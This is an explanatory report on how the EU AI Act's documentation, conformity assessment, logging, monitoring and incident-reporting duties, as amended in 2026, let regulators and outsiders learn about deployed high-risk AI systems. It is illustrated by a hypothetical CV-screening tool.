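# What documentation, conformity assessment and market surveillance duties let outsiders learn about deployed AI systems

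## Product-safety rules applied to AI

A company that sells a toy, a lift or a pacemaker in the European Union has to write down how the product works (technical documentation), check it against legal requirements before sale (conformity assessment), and answer to a public authority that can take it off the market (market surveillance). The EU's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, extends these duties to certain AI systems, including software that ranks job applicants or scores borrowers. The duties are meant to make products comply with the law, but they also produce records that are often the best account outsiders have of how a company built a system and how the system has performed since. Regulators and auditors can use many of these records, but researchers, journalists and the people a system has assessed can use far fewer.

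### The model of 1985

Until the mid-1980s the European Community tried to set out in legislation the technical details of how to build products. Ministers usually had to agree on each directive unanimously, and negotiating one could take ten years. In May 1985 the governments switched to the "new approach", which the EU has used to regulate most industrial goods since.

The legislation sets essential requirements in general terms, such as that a toy must not present a choking hazard. Standards bodies, chiefly the European committees CEN and CENELEC, work out the detail in harmonised standards. Manufacturers don't have to follow a standard, but those that do are presumed to comply once the EU has cited it in its Official Journal. The manufacturer then carries out the conformity assessment, signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark. For more dangerous products, the assessment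 must involve a notified body, an independent organisation (often a commercial testing company) that a member state has designated for this work.

For most goods, no authority approves the product before it goes on sale. National market surveillance authorities check goods that are already on sale and can order a manufacturer to change, withdraw or recall them. The manufacturer writes and keeps the safety evidence, and an authority normally sees it only after asking for it. This saves a lot of work for products such as kettles, whose owners soon notice if they are dangerous. But a woman whom a hiring tool ranks too low sees only a rejection letter, so she may not notice the error.

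That difference is roughly why the EU wanted a law for AI. According to *AI Act*, the European Commission's introduction to the law, people often cannot find out why an AI system reached a decision, which makes it hard to tell whether an employer or a benefits office has treated someone unfairly, and existing legislation did not deal with this well enough. The Act therefore covers fundamental rights as well as health and safety. In the preamble to their 2026 amendment, reproduced online in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, legislators named the risks they had in mind: bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy or robustness, openness to attack, and a lack of transparency.

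Product-safety rules do not fit AI perfectly. A laboratory can measure how hot a kettle's handle gets, but whether a hiring tool discriminates depends on who applies, for which jobs, and what the recruiter does with the ranking. The EU AI Act therefore ties the assessment to the system's intended purpose, meaning the use, context and conditions that its maker states. This is workable, but it means the maker's own description determines what the assessment covers.

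The full set of requirements applies only to high-risk AI systems, which the Act defines in two annexes. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as hiring, education, credit scoring and law enforcement. Annex I lists product laws, and covers AI that is a safety component of a regulated product or is such a product itself, as much medical software is. Cars, aircraft and, since July 2026, machinery are in a separate part of Annex I. Very little of the Act applies to them directly, and their own sector laws are supposed to adopt the requirements instead. General-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, have separate rules. Most AI falls under none of these rules. An estimate from the time of the original proposal, which the European Commission still cited in 2026, put the unregulated share of AI systems at 85%.

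### From design to recall

Under the Act, a company that develops software to rank job applicants and sells it under its own name is the provider, and an employer that uses the software is the deployer. During design, the provider has to identify risks, examine its training data, and build in event logs and a way for humans to oversee the system. It also writes the technical documentation, which describes the system and shows how it meets the requirements.

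A provider completes a conformity assessment before selling its system. The provider of a hiring tool does this alone, under a procedure called internal control. Among the Annex III uses, notified bodies currently have a role only in biometrics, such as facial recognition. A manufacturer of AI medical devices follows the assessment that medical-device law already requires, with the AI requirements added. After the assessment, the hiring tool's provider signs a declaration of conformity, registers the system in an EU database and gives the employer instructions for use.

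Once the software is running, the employer has to follow those instructions, assign someone to oversee the system, and keep its logs. The provider carries out post-market monitoring, which means collecting and analysing data on how the system performs after sale. The provider also has to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority. These are listed harms that the system leads to, from a death to a breach of fundamental-rights law. If the system is substantially modified, the provider may need a new conformity assessment. The authority can demand the file, investigate, and order a correction, a withdrawal (no further supply) or a recall, which for software may mean switching it off.

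Under the 2026 amendment, if our company had built its tool on a general-purpose model it had also developed, the supervisor would be the European Commission's AI Office instead of the national authority.

### A record, a reader and a running system

Whether a record exists, who may see it, and whether it matches the system in use are separate questions that are easy to confuse.

The provider of the hiring tool may never have written a file, either because the law did not cover the system or because the provider decided that it did not. A right of access does not help in that case. If a complete and accurate file does exist, only an authority may be allowed to open it, so a rejected applicant learns nothing from it. Even if the applicant can read the whole file, it may describe the version that the provider assessed, while the employer uses a later version to fill a kind of job that the provider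 never considered.

This kind of mismatch is the hardest failure to detect from documents alone, because an outdated file can look exactly like a current one. Someone has to compare the file with other evidence, such as logs, tests on the running system or incident reports. Researchers who count published documents can therefore usefully measure how many are public, but they learn almost nothing about whether the documents are accurate.

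### What applies in December 2026

Most of the duties in the hiring example do not yet bind anyone. The Act applies in stages:

| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain AI practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | The AI Office's enforcement powers over those providers; transparency duties for chatbots and AI-generated content |
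| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for Annex III systems |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for Annex I products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists what authorities have been able to enforce since August 2026: the rules on general-purpose models, the prohibitions, the transparency rules and the duty to support AI literacy among staff. The list does not include the rules on high-risk systems.

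General-purpose models are the one area where a duty to keep technical documentation and a regulator's power to demand it are both in force. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains that, for the most advanced models, the AI Office can now request information, ask for access to a model to evaluate it, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. The Commission says its first choice is informal "technical compliance dialogues", but the first formal requests for information went out on 24 August 2026, three weeks after the powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

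High-risk systems under Annex III were originally due to comply from 2 August 2026, and those under Annex I a year later. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, delayed the first date by sixteen months and the second by twelve. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the Annex III rules would have started.

In recitals 2 and 40, the legislators blame the delay on missing standards and guidance, and on member states that were slow to set up their authorities and the framework for conformity assessment. They argue that keeping to the original date would have raised costs without justification. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, supports the claim about standards. It records two missed deadlines in 2025 and only one finished standard by October 2026.

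Under the European Commission's proposal, which officials explained in its *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), the rules would have begun some months after the Commission confirmed that standards and other support were available, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible dates. Parliament and the member states kept only those two dates, so the requirements will now start whether or not the standards are ready, unless legislators postpone them again.

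Not all critics wanted more regulation. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act too demanding on high-risk systems and dismisses the amendment as "more cosmetic than real", a way for Brussels to buy time. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* also reports, without criticism, that legislators left the core obligations unchanged. The amendment therefore mainly delays what outsiders can learn from the records, though the treatment of older systems causes a second, less obvious loss.

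### Systems already on the market

Even in December 2027, the requirements will not cover every hiring tool in use. Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to a high-risk system that was on the market before the start date only if its design changes significantly from that date on. *Digital Omnibus AI*, a guide by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, interprets the cut-off as moving with the new start date for each class of system. If that is right, the postponement not only delayed the records but also means that Annex III products released during the extra sixteen months may never need them.

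The exemption applies to a system's type and model, not just to units already sold. Under Recital 39 in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a provider that lawfully put one unit on the market before the cut-off can keep selling units of the same type and model with no additional obligations, as long as the design stays the same. A recruitment package that first went on sale in November 2027 could therefore reach new employers in 2029 without any conformity assessment. Article 111(2) exempts such systems from the whole Act except the prohibitions, so a literal reading also frees their providers from incident reporting.

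How long the exemption lasts depends on what counts as a significant change. A recital to the original Act treats the term as equivalent in substance to "substantial modification", which is roughly a change that the provider did not foresee in the initial conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. It is unclear how this applies to a system that never had an initial assessment. Vendors update software often. Replacing the language model underneath a hiring tool would presumably count, and a routine bug fix presumably would not, but many possible updates fall between the two. The provider is the first to decide whether a change is significant, and an outsider who wanted to check that decision would need a version history, which the Act does not require an exempt provider to keep.

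Providers and deployers of older systems intended for public authorities must bring them into compliance by 2 August 2030, even if their design does not change. The law sets this deadline in its paragraph about older systems, so the more natural reading is that a new system first sold to a welfare office in 2028 must comply from the start. Cooley, another law firm, instead presents 2030 as the deadline for public-sector high-risk systems in general.

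### Incident reporting before anything is high-risk

The amendment postponed the sections of the Act that classify systems as high-risk and contain the requirements and most of the duties, but not the chapter on post-market monitoring, incident reporting and market surveillance. That chapter therefore follows the general start date of 2 August 2026. An online edition of the European Union's *Article 73*, which covers incident reporting, still gives that date. Read alone, the article seems to oblige providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents today.

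By the European Commission's reasoning, no such providers exist yet. In slides for member-state officials in December 2025, it argued that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply, so duties elsewhere in the Act may formally apply but "do not yet have practical effect". The slides concerned the proposed amendment and used a person's right to an explanation of a decision as their example, but the reasoning also covers incident reporting under the enacted text, which postpones the same sections. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a notice from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, that takes the amendment into account, lists the start of incident reporting as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products.

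The Commission is probably right that incident reporting moves with classification, because without the classification rules there is no way to tell whose incidents the article covers. The drafting history offers a weak argument for the opposite view. The original Act delayed the classification rule for Annex I products together with "the corresponding obligations in this Regulation", and the new version drops those words, which legislators could have kept if they wanted incident reporting to be delayed too. The Commission's guidance on incident reporting could settle the question, but it had issued only a draft when the Future of Privacy Forum reviewed progress in the summer of 2026, and the Court of Justice has the last word on what EU law means.

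Authorities can already use the market surveillance chapter against prohibited practices and breaches of the transparency rules, but they cannot yet ask the provider of a hiring tool for the file that the high-risk rules will require.

### Evidence from other laws and countries

No provider is yet required to have documentation for a high-risk system or to report incidents under Article 73, though some companies have no doubt started on their documentation early. Nobody can study how well these duties work yet, so the evidence has to come from places where comparable duties already apply.

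Medical devices are the closest case, because the EU has applied the same product-safety model to them since the 1990s. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration publishes summaries of many of its device reviews, along with reports of malfunctions and injuries. American regulators have required crash reports on automated driving since 2021, and New York City has enforced a rule on bias audits for hiring tools since 2023. Developers of large language models publish documents about their models, partly by choice. Courts and freedom-of-information requests have revealed records about systems that governments use.

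All of these settings differ from the AI Act in important ways. New York's rule binds the employer, while the Act places most duties on the company that developed the software. A hospital can usually recognise that a pacemaker has failed, but discrimination by a ranking tool may show up only in statistics that no single employer holds. A result from one of these settings is therefore most likely to apply to the Act where the people who write the records are in a similar position and have similar reasons to be candid or to keep quiet.

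## What providers of high-risk systems must record, check and report

Suppose a software company in Vienna sells a CV-screening tool to employers across the EU. The tool extracts each applicant's education and work history from the CV and sends it to a large language model that another company runs. The model returns a score from 0 to 100, and recruiters use the ranking to decide whom to interview. Eight months after launch, the model's maker updates it, and applicants with a gap in their work history begin to score lower. Women take more career breaks than men, so fewer women get interviews, but nobody at the software company or the employers notices.

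Once the rules for Annex III systems apply in December 2027, the company will have to keep several kinds of records about a tool like this. Some would help an investigator find the problem with career gaps, but others might not, even if they were complete and accurate.

### Risk management

Article 9 requires a risk management process that runs for the whole life of the system. The provider identifies known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, in normal use and under foreseeable misuse. The provider then takes measures against those risks, tests the system, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It repeats these steps as data comes in from the system's use.

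The resulting record shows what the company thought could go wrong, when it thought so, and what it did about it. A provider that wrote "career gaps may lower women's scores" in 2027 and then did nothing would find it hard to plead surprise in 2029. (This also gives a cautious legal department a reason to keep the list short.)

In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked out what a provider of this kind of tool would have to document. With developers and compliance staff at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, they broke Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV down into 94 checklist items and 488 questions. They have not yet tested the checklist on a real system. One question covers the risks of building on someone else's model, including updates that the provider does not control. A company that took this question seriously would have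 foreseen the Vienna problem in general terms, but not that the change would involve career gaps.

The provider also decides how much risk is acceptable. Article 9 requires tests against metrics and thresholds set in advance, but the provider chooses the thresholds. An investigator can check whether the tool met the company's own limit on a measure such as the score gap between men and women, but has to argue separately about whether that limit was adequate.

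### The technical documentation

The provider must write the technical documentation before sale, keep it up to date, and retain it for ten years. Under Article 11, its purpose is to "demonstrate that the high-risk AI system complies" with the requirements. Readers should therefore expect it to present evidence that supports the provider's case, rather than a full record of the provider's work.

The minimum contents are in the European Commission's *Annex IV*, an online edition of the Act's list of nine points. For the CV tool, they would come out roughly like this:

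| Point of Annex IV | In the CV tool's file | Missing from the file |
|---|---|---|
| 1. General description | Intended purpose (say, ranking applicants for office jobs), version, instructions for recruiters | The jobs for which employers really use it |
| 2. Design and development | Instructions sent to the language model, scoring method, test data, signed test reports, security measures | The model's training, beyond what its maker discloses |
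| 3. Performance and control | Accuracy overall and for particular groups, foreseeable unintended outcomes, human oversight | Groups that the provider did not measure |
| 4. Choice of metrics | Reasons for measuring, say, agreement with experienced recruiters | Whether those recruiters chose well |
| 5. Risk management | The process under Article 9 | Risks that nobody thought of |
| 6. Changes | Relevant changes that the provider made | Changes that the model's maker made unannounced |
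| 7. Standards | Harmonised standards applied, or the provider's own solutions | Independent confirmation that the provider applied them properly |
| 8. Declaration of conformity | A copy | Evidence for the declaration |
| 9. Monitoring after sale | The system and plan for collecting data | The data |

The test reports under point 2 are probably the most valuable item for an outsider. Annex IV requires the people responsible to date and sign them, which commits the company to specific results on a specific date. An investigator with access to the tool can try to reproduce those results.

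Whether that works depends on how the provider tested for bias. One method is to use real applicants' data, including their ethnicity or health. The European Union's 2026 amendment allows this under a new Article 4a, which replaces a similar rule in the original Act, but only if synthetic or anonymised data would not be adequate. The provider may not let other parties access the sensitive data, and must delete it once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. These privacy rules are sensible, but an auditor who arrives a year later may be unable to recalculate the results in the signed report because the data has been deleted.

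In the other method, the provider invents pairs of CVs that are identical except for one detail, such as a two-year gap, and compares their scores. Anyone can rerun this test on a later version of the tool, which is what the example calls for.

The file is weakest on the language model. As Punzi and colleagues point out, the Act entitles a company that builds on a model to much less documentation than the model's maker must prepare for the authorities. The Vienna company can still test the model from outside, for example by removing one item from a CV at a time and checking how the score changes. If the model's weights are public, the company can also analyse which features of a CV influence the result. With a closed model, it relies largely on the maker's summary but is still legally responsible for the whole tool.

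Article 25(4) is supposed to fill this gap. It requires the provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs, and the 2026 amendment makes breaches punishable by fines. A small company may still struggle to get what it needs from a large model developer. Punzi and colleagues note that the model developers have most of the bargaining power, and that the AI Office has not published the voluntary contract terms that the Act provides for.

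Smaller firms may also write less. The original Act already let small and medium-sized enterprises present the Annex IV information in a simplified way, and the amendment extends this to small mid-caps (companies with up to roughly 750 employees). The European Commission's *Article 11*, an online edition of the amended text, requires the Commission to design a form for these companies and notified bodies to accept it. Many vendors of hiring software are presumably small enough to qualify. All nine points still apply, so the effect depends on how much detail the form requires. Little is lost if it requires accuracy by group and test reports, but if a company can describe its testing in two sentences, the file would lose the part that is easiest to check.

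### Logs

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs should help people recognise risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring by the provider and deployer. The Act lists minimum log contents for remote biometric identification, such as a camera network that searches crowds for a face, but not for hiring tools. These contents include the times of use and the people who verified a match.

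Standards may eventually specify what logs must contain. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists two European standards on logging, both still drafts in early 2026. Until a standard settles the matter, one provider may store every CV, the score and the version of the language model, while another stores an applicant number and a score, and both could say that they comply.

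With the fuller log, an analyst could plot the scores of applicants with career gaps and see the scores drop on the day of the update. With the thinner log, the analyst could see only that some people scored lower than others. Neither log is likely to contain the applicant's gender, the recruiter's reasons, or any information about how a rejected applicant would have done in the job.

Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The period must suit the system's intended purpose, and other laws may change it. The Vienna company will probably hold most of the logs if the tool runs on its servers, and the employer probably will if it doesn't. A woman who first suspects a pattern a year after her rejection may find that both have lawfully deleted the entries about her.

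### Quality management and internal control

In addition to technical documentation of the product, Article 17 requires a quality management system that describes how the company works. It consists of written policies and procedures on matters such as design, testing, data, modifications and incident reports, and it sets out what each manager is accountable for. At the Vienna company, it would show who has to approve a new version of the language model and which tests have to come first, but not whether staff actually ran those tests.

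The 2026 amendment relaxes this duty too. The effort must be proportionate to the provider's size, and small and medium-sized firms without partner or linked companies may meet some elements in a simplified way. The original Act allowed only microenterprises to do this.

Before selling the CV tool, the company carries out its conformity assessment by internal control. It checks its quality management system against Article 17 and its technical documentation against the requirements, then confirms that its development process and monitoring match the documentation. *Article 43*, published online by the European Commission, requires this procedure for points 2 to 8 of Annex III, which cover critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

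So no outsider has to read the CV tool's documentation before employers start using it. The first outsider to read it may well be an authority that already suspects something is wrong. Legislators explained in the preamble to the original Act that professional certifiers have their experience in product safety, and that the risks here are of a different kind. That is a fair point about certifiers, but it does not make a company a good judge of its own work, and the company's check will miss errors that its staff share.

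The Commission can involve notified bodies in conformity assessment for these uses by adopting a delegated act, which amends or supplements details of a law. It would have to consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have the capacity for this work. The effectiveness of internal control will be hard to judge, because it produces no outside findings for the Commission to compare with the providers' own.

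### Biometric systems and regulated products

Providers of biometric systems can choose between internal control and assessment by a notified body, but only if they have applied harmonised standards (or the common specifications that the Commission can issue as a substitute) to show that they meet the requirements. If no standard exists, or the provider applied only part of it, a notified body must assess both the quality management system and the technical documentation. Because the standards are incomplete, a provider that had to comply today would presumably need a notified body. The provider chooses which one to use, except that the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body for systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities will use.

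Products such as medical devices and lifts follow their own sector's procedure with the AI requirements added, and the manufacturer writes a single set of documentation for both laws. The European Union rewrote this part of Article 43 in 2026. The assessment must now also cover the provider's quality management system, and a product that also appears in Annex III follows its sector's procedure. For example, an emotion-recognition function in a medical device would go through the medical-device procedure. Notified bodies that already work under a sector law may also assess compliance with the AI requirements if they meet certain conditions, and must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

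Some sector laws let a manufacturer assess its own product, without an outside assessor, if it has applied harmonised standards. The manufacturer can still do this when the product contains high-risk AI, as long as it has also applied standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements.

Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, argue that this reliance on sector law leads to a classification that takes too little account of risks specific to AI. The criticism seems right, at least for the threshold. A product counts as high-risk under Annex I only if its sector law requires a third-party assessment, and legislators wrote many of those laws with mechanical, electrical or chemical hazards in mind. If the sector law doesn't require that assessment, the AI inside the product creates no Annex I duties, however unpredictable it is.

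Two further changes in the amendment could reduce the records kept on products. The first is that machinery now falls under its own sector law. The Commission must add requirements to that law that reflect the Act's rules on documentation, quality management, log retention, monitoring and incident reports, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. If the Commission does this faithfully, someone investigating a robot accident will find much the same records as under the Act.

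The other change requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts by 2 August 2027. These will specify where providers of other Annex I products may limit their duties under Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 because sector law already offers equal or better protection. Those articles cover technical documentation and logs, but not monitoring or incident reports. Two laws can protect people equally well while requiring very different records, so whether outsiders lose any information will depend on which duties the Commission picks.

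### Declaration and registration

After the assessment, the provider of the CV tool signs an EU declaration of conformity (Article 47), which names the system, states that the provider takes sole responsibility for its compliance, and lists any standards applied. The provider keeps the declaration for ten years and adds the CE mark, which can be digital. The signature shows who is responsible if the declaration turns out to be false, but neither the declaration nor the mark contains evidence about the tool.

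Under Article 49, the company must also enter the tool in the EU database. The entry covers the intended purpose, a short description of the inputs and operating logic, the countries of sale, a copy of the declaration, and the instructions for use, but no test results. A trade union could learn from the entry that the tool exists and that its maker recommends it for office jobs. If the union then found a private hospital using the tool to choose nurses, it would have grounds for a complaint. It would have to find the hospital some other way, because private employers, unlike public authorities, don't have to register their use of Annex III systems. Annex I products need no entry.

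### Post-market monitoring

Records made before a system is sold cannot show faults that appear after launch. Article 72 therefore requires the provider to collect, document and analyse data from deployers or other sources on the system's performance throughout its life, and to check that the system still complies.

The plan for doing this belongs in the technical documentation. For the CV tool, the plan might cover monthly score averages, how often recruiters overrule the ranking, and the shares of men and of women who reach the shortlist. Punzi and colleagues suggest automatic alerts when a measure such as demographic parity, which compares selection rates between groups, crosses a threshold.

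Only the last of these measures would reliably catch the career-gap problem. The average score could stay the same while applicants with gaps lose points and others gain them. Recruiters would probably not overrule the ranking more often, because nothing on their screen would look odd.

It is hard for the provider to count the women on shortlists because it sees only CVs, while the employers meet the applicants. Suppose an employer shortlists eight applicants for a post, and after the update three of them are women instead of four. That employer could not tell the difference from chance. If the same happens at 500 employers with one post each, the number of women falls from 2,000 to 1,500 out of 4,000, which is far too large a drop to be chance. Only the provider can add up these figures, and only if the employers record gender and share it. The Act requires deployers to pass relevant information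 to the provider, but it does not specify gender statistics or any other particular figure.

The original Act required the Commission to set a template for monitoring plans in a binding implementing act. The 2026 amendment replaces this requirement with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, three months before the Annex III rules start. Legislators say in the preamble that this gives providers the flexibility to fit monitoring to their organisation, but it also makes plans harder to compare. An authority reviewing plans from five vendors of hiring software may find five different definitions of a shortlist and no common measure of bias.

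### Serious incidents

Monitoring data stays with the provider unless someone asks for it. An incident report is different, because the provider has to send it to an authority without being asked. Article 73 requires one when an incident or malfunction of a high-risk system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm. The deadlines differ:

| Harm | Latest time for the report |
|---|---|
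| Death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health | 10 days for a death, otherwise 15 days |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |
| Serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days |

The two-day limit also applies to a "widespread infringement", which is roughly a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests in several member states. Each limit runs from when the provider (or sometimes the deployer) becomes aware of the incident. These are outer limits, and a provider must report immediately once it establishes a link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one.

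Hiring tools rarely cause deaths or damage power grids, so the Vienna company would be reporting a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, specifically the EU's ban on sex discrimination in employment. The two-day limit would apply if the tool put women at a disadvantage in enough countries at once. In this example, no deadline starts because nobody is aware of any breach.

Even a company that notices the falling share of women might hesitate to report it. EU law allows an employer to use a criterion that disadvantages women if the criterion serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means, and lawyers can argue for years about whether recent work experience qualifies. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) also notes that many terms in the definition of a serious incident are vague or undefined. Reports about hiring tools are therefore likely to be rarer, relative to the harm done, than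 reports about machines that injure people.

A report on the career-gap problem would need to identify the tool, the period and the employers affected, and give the suspected cause and the correction. The first version can be incomplete. Bias that the company caught in testing before it affected any applicant would not appear in a report, because it led to no harm.

The provider must then investigate its own system, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before making any change that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule protects evidence well if the software is on the provider's own servers. In the example, however, the cause lies in a model that another company runs. Article 73 does not stop that company from retiring the version that processed the CVs, after which nobody could rerun them.

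The report normally goes to the authority of the member state where the incident happened. That authority must take appropriate measures within seven days and notify the European Commission immediately. If fundamental rights are at stake, it also informs the public bodies that protect them, such as equality bodies. Article 73 does not require anyone to publish the report.

The European Union's exceptions to incident reporting affect later counts of incidents. For medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental-rights obligations, and deaths and injuries go through the separate reporting system for devices. The same limit applies to Annex III systems whose providers have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws. Readers could therefore infer little about AI in hospitals from a low number of deaths in Article 73 reports. Since the 2026 amendment, providers that the AI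 Office supervises report to it instead, and it forwards the information to the authority in the provider's home state, which may not be where the harm occurred.

Article 73 required the Commission to publish guidance by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft with a reporting template on 26 September (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025), and the consultation ran until 7 November. The law firm Latham & Watkins (2025) expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026, but there is no sign of one as of early December. The delay has done little harm so far because, in practice, the reporting duty starts when the high-risk rules apply.

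According to DLA Piper, the draft tries to clarify the vague terms, separate the roles of the companies involved, and explain how the duty fits with other reporting laws. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) lists early warning and transparency among the Commission's purposes for incident reporting. The final wording on fundamental rights will matter most for tools like the Vienna company's, because it could determine whether providers must report on the basis of a suspicious statistic or may wait for something closer to proof.

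### Changes that require a new assessment

A system must undergo a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification (an unforeseen change that affects its compliance or intended purpose), even if the same employer keeps using it.

The update in the example seems to qualify because the Vienna company did not plan it and it made the tool less accurate for one group of applicants. But the company could only reach that conclusion if it knew about the update and tested its effects. It could protect itself by paying for access to a fixed version of the model, if the maker offers one, and testing each new version with its paired CVs before switching.

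Under Article 43, changes to a system that keeps learning after sale do not count as substantial modifications if the provider planned them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. If the CV tool adjusted its scoring every month in response to recruiters' choices, the provider could avoid repeating the assessment by describing the method and its limits in advance. An outsider could test a narrow description, such as "no group's average score may move by more than two points", but a broad one would let the tool change a great deal without a new assessment.

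The problem grows with AI agents, which carry out several steps by themselves. Nannini and colleagues describe recruitment agents that screen CVs, hold a first interview by chat, book appointments and write rejection emails. They conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways the provider cannot trace. This follows if the provider must be able to show that the tool in use still matches the one it assessed. Under internal control, though, the provider itself must notice the drift and carry out the new assessment.

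A customer becomes a provider if it makes certain changes to a system. An employer that sets up a general chatbot to rank applicants, for example, has given it a high-risk purpose and takes on the provider's duties. The 2026 amendment specifies that the chatbot's maker must then supply sufficient technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. The maker is exempt if it has clearly stated that its product is not to be changed into a high-risk system. A sentence in the terms of use might be enough, and the employer would then have to document a system whose internal workings it knows little about. It seems more likely that many employers will paste CVs into the chatbot without documenting anything.

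### Systems that the provider considers not high-risk

A provider can also conclude that its system falls outside the high-risk rules even though Annex III lists the use. Article 6(3) allows this if the system poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, including by not materially influencing the outcome of decisions. It has to meet at least one of four conditions:

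- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a human has already completed.
- It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a human properly reviews it.
- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling means using automated processing to evaluate someone's personal characteristics, such as their likely performance at work. The CV tool scores applicants on their likely job performance, so the Vienna company cannot use the exemption.

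The case would be different if the company separately sold the first stage of its tool, as a program that only copies details from CVs into a standard form. The preamble to the original Act gives converting unstructured data into structured data as an example of a narrow procedural task. But such a program can change who gets an interview if it leaves out foreign degrees or turns parental leave into an unexplained gap. If another company built the program into a ranking tool, that company's documentation would have to cover it. If an employer connected the two products itself, neither product's records might cover the errors.

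An exempt provider avoids the technical documentation, logs, conformity assessment, monitoring plan and incident reports. Before sale, it must document its reasons for using the exemption. It must also show those reasons to a national authority on request and register the system in the EU database.

The European Union's 2026 amendment kept this registration but deleted two of its fields, one listing the member states where the system was on sale and the other briefly summarizing the provider's grounds for considering the system not high-risk. In the preamble, legislators describe the entries as crucial for market surveillance and public accountability, and the change as a more proportionate requirement. The entry still shows which of the four conditions the provider relied on, so a researcher who looked up the CV-copying program would find "narrow procedural task" but no explanation of why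 the provider thought it applied.

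## Who may see the records and test high-risk systems

A woman whom the Vienna company's tool ranked too low suspects that it counted three years of childcare against her. The company or the employer holds the technical documentation, test data and logs that could show whether the tool did so, and she has no right to read any of them. She can ask for an explanation or try to get an authority to investigate. The authority may see almost everything the company holds but must keep most of what it finds confidential.

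The table shows what each outsider may obtain. Some of these rights have formally applied since August 2026, so the last column gives the date from which each is useful in practice.

| Who | What they may obtain | Condition | In practice from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notified body | Documentation, data sets, own tests; trained model and parameters | The provider needs or chooses an outside assessment; model access only as a last resort | Before sale, once a provider applies |
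| Market surveillance authority | Documentation, data sets, inspections; source code | Necessary for its task; source code only as a last resort | December 2027 (Annex III), August 2028 (Annex I) |
| AI Office | The same, plus orders to explain a system and preserve data | The provider also developed the model, or the system is part of a very large platform | December 2027; August 2026 for prohibitions and transparency duties |
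| Body protecting fundamental rights | Records under the Act; tests of a high-risk system | Necessary for its mandate; goes through the market surveillance authority | As for that authority |
| Deployer | Instructions for use; logs under its control | Uses the system | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Affected person | Explanation of a decision | Significant decision based on an Annex III system | December 2027; now under data protection law |
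| Public | Entries in the EU database | Not for policing, migration or critical infrastructure | December 2027 |
| Researchers | No general right; data from very large platforms | Approval by a regulator for non-public data | October 2025 for non-public data |

### Notified bodies

No notified body will examine the CV tool, but a company selling cameras that pick out banned fans at a football stadium would probably need one.

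The European Commission's *Annex VII*, an online edition of the Act's rules for this assessment, describes what the notified body can examine and test. The body reads the technical documentation and, where relevant, gets full access to the training, validation and testing data, if appropriate through a remote connection. It can require more evidence or further tests from the provider. If it isn't satisfied with the provider's tests, it must carry out adequate tests itself. It may make a reasoned request for the trained model and its parameters, the numbers set during training, only after all other reasonable means have failed.

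Suppose the camera company reports equal error rates for people with light and dark skin. The notified body could look through the test photos, notice that nearly all show people in daylight, and run a test with footage from an evening match. If the error rates then differed and nobody could explain why, the body would have good grounds for asking to inspect the model itself.

A notified body does not get the source code. In *High-risk AI transparency?*, which compares the access rights of oversight bodies, Söderlund (2025) notes that the original proposal did give notified bodies the code. Söderlund suspects that legislators removed it because providers feared leaks from notified bodies, which often outsource their work. The loss is probably smaller than it sounds, because most of a machine-learning system's behaviour comes from its parameters, and the code around them is often fairly standard.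 But the code may still contain the threshold a programmer set for declaring a match.

A notified body also keeps its access after the sale. It carries out periodic audits, may visit the places where the provider develops and tests the system, and can test the system again. The provider must tell it about planned changes that could affect compliance. It is therefore better placed than most outsiders to notice when the file no longer matches the product. In 2026, the European Union extended most of these powers to assessments of Annex I products, such as medical devices.

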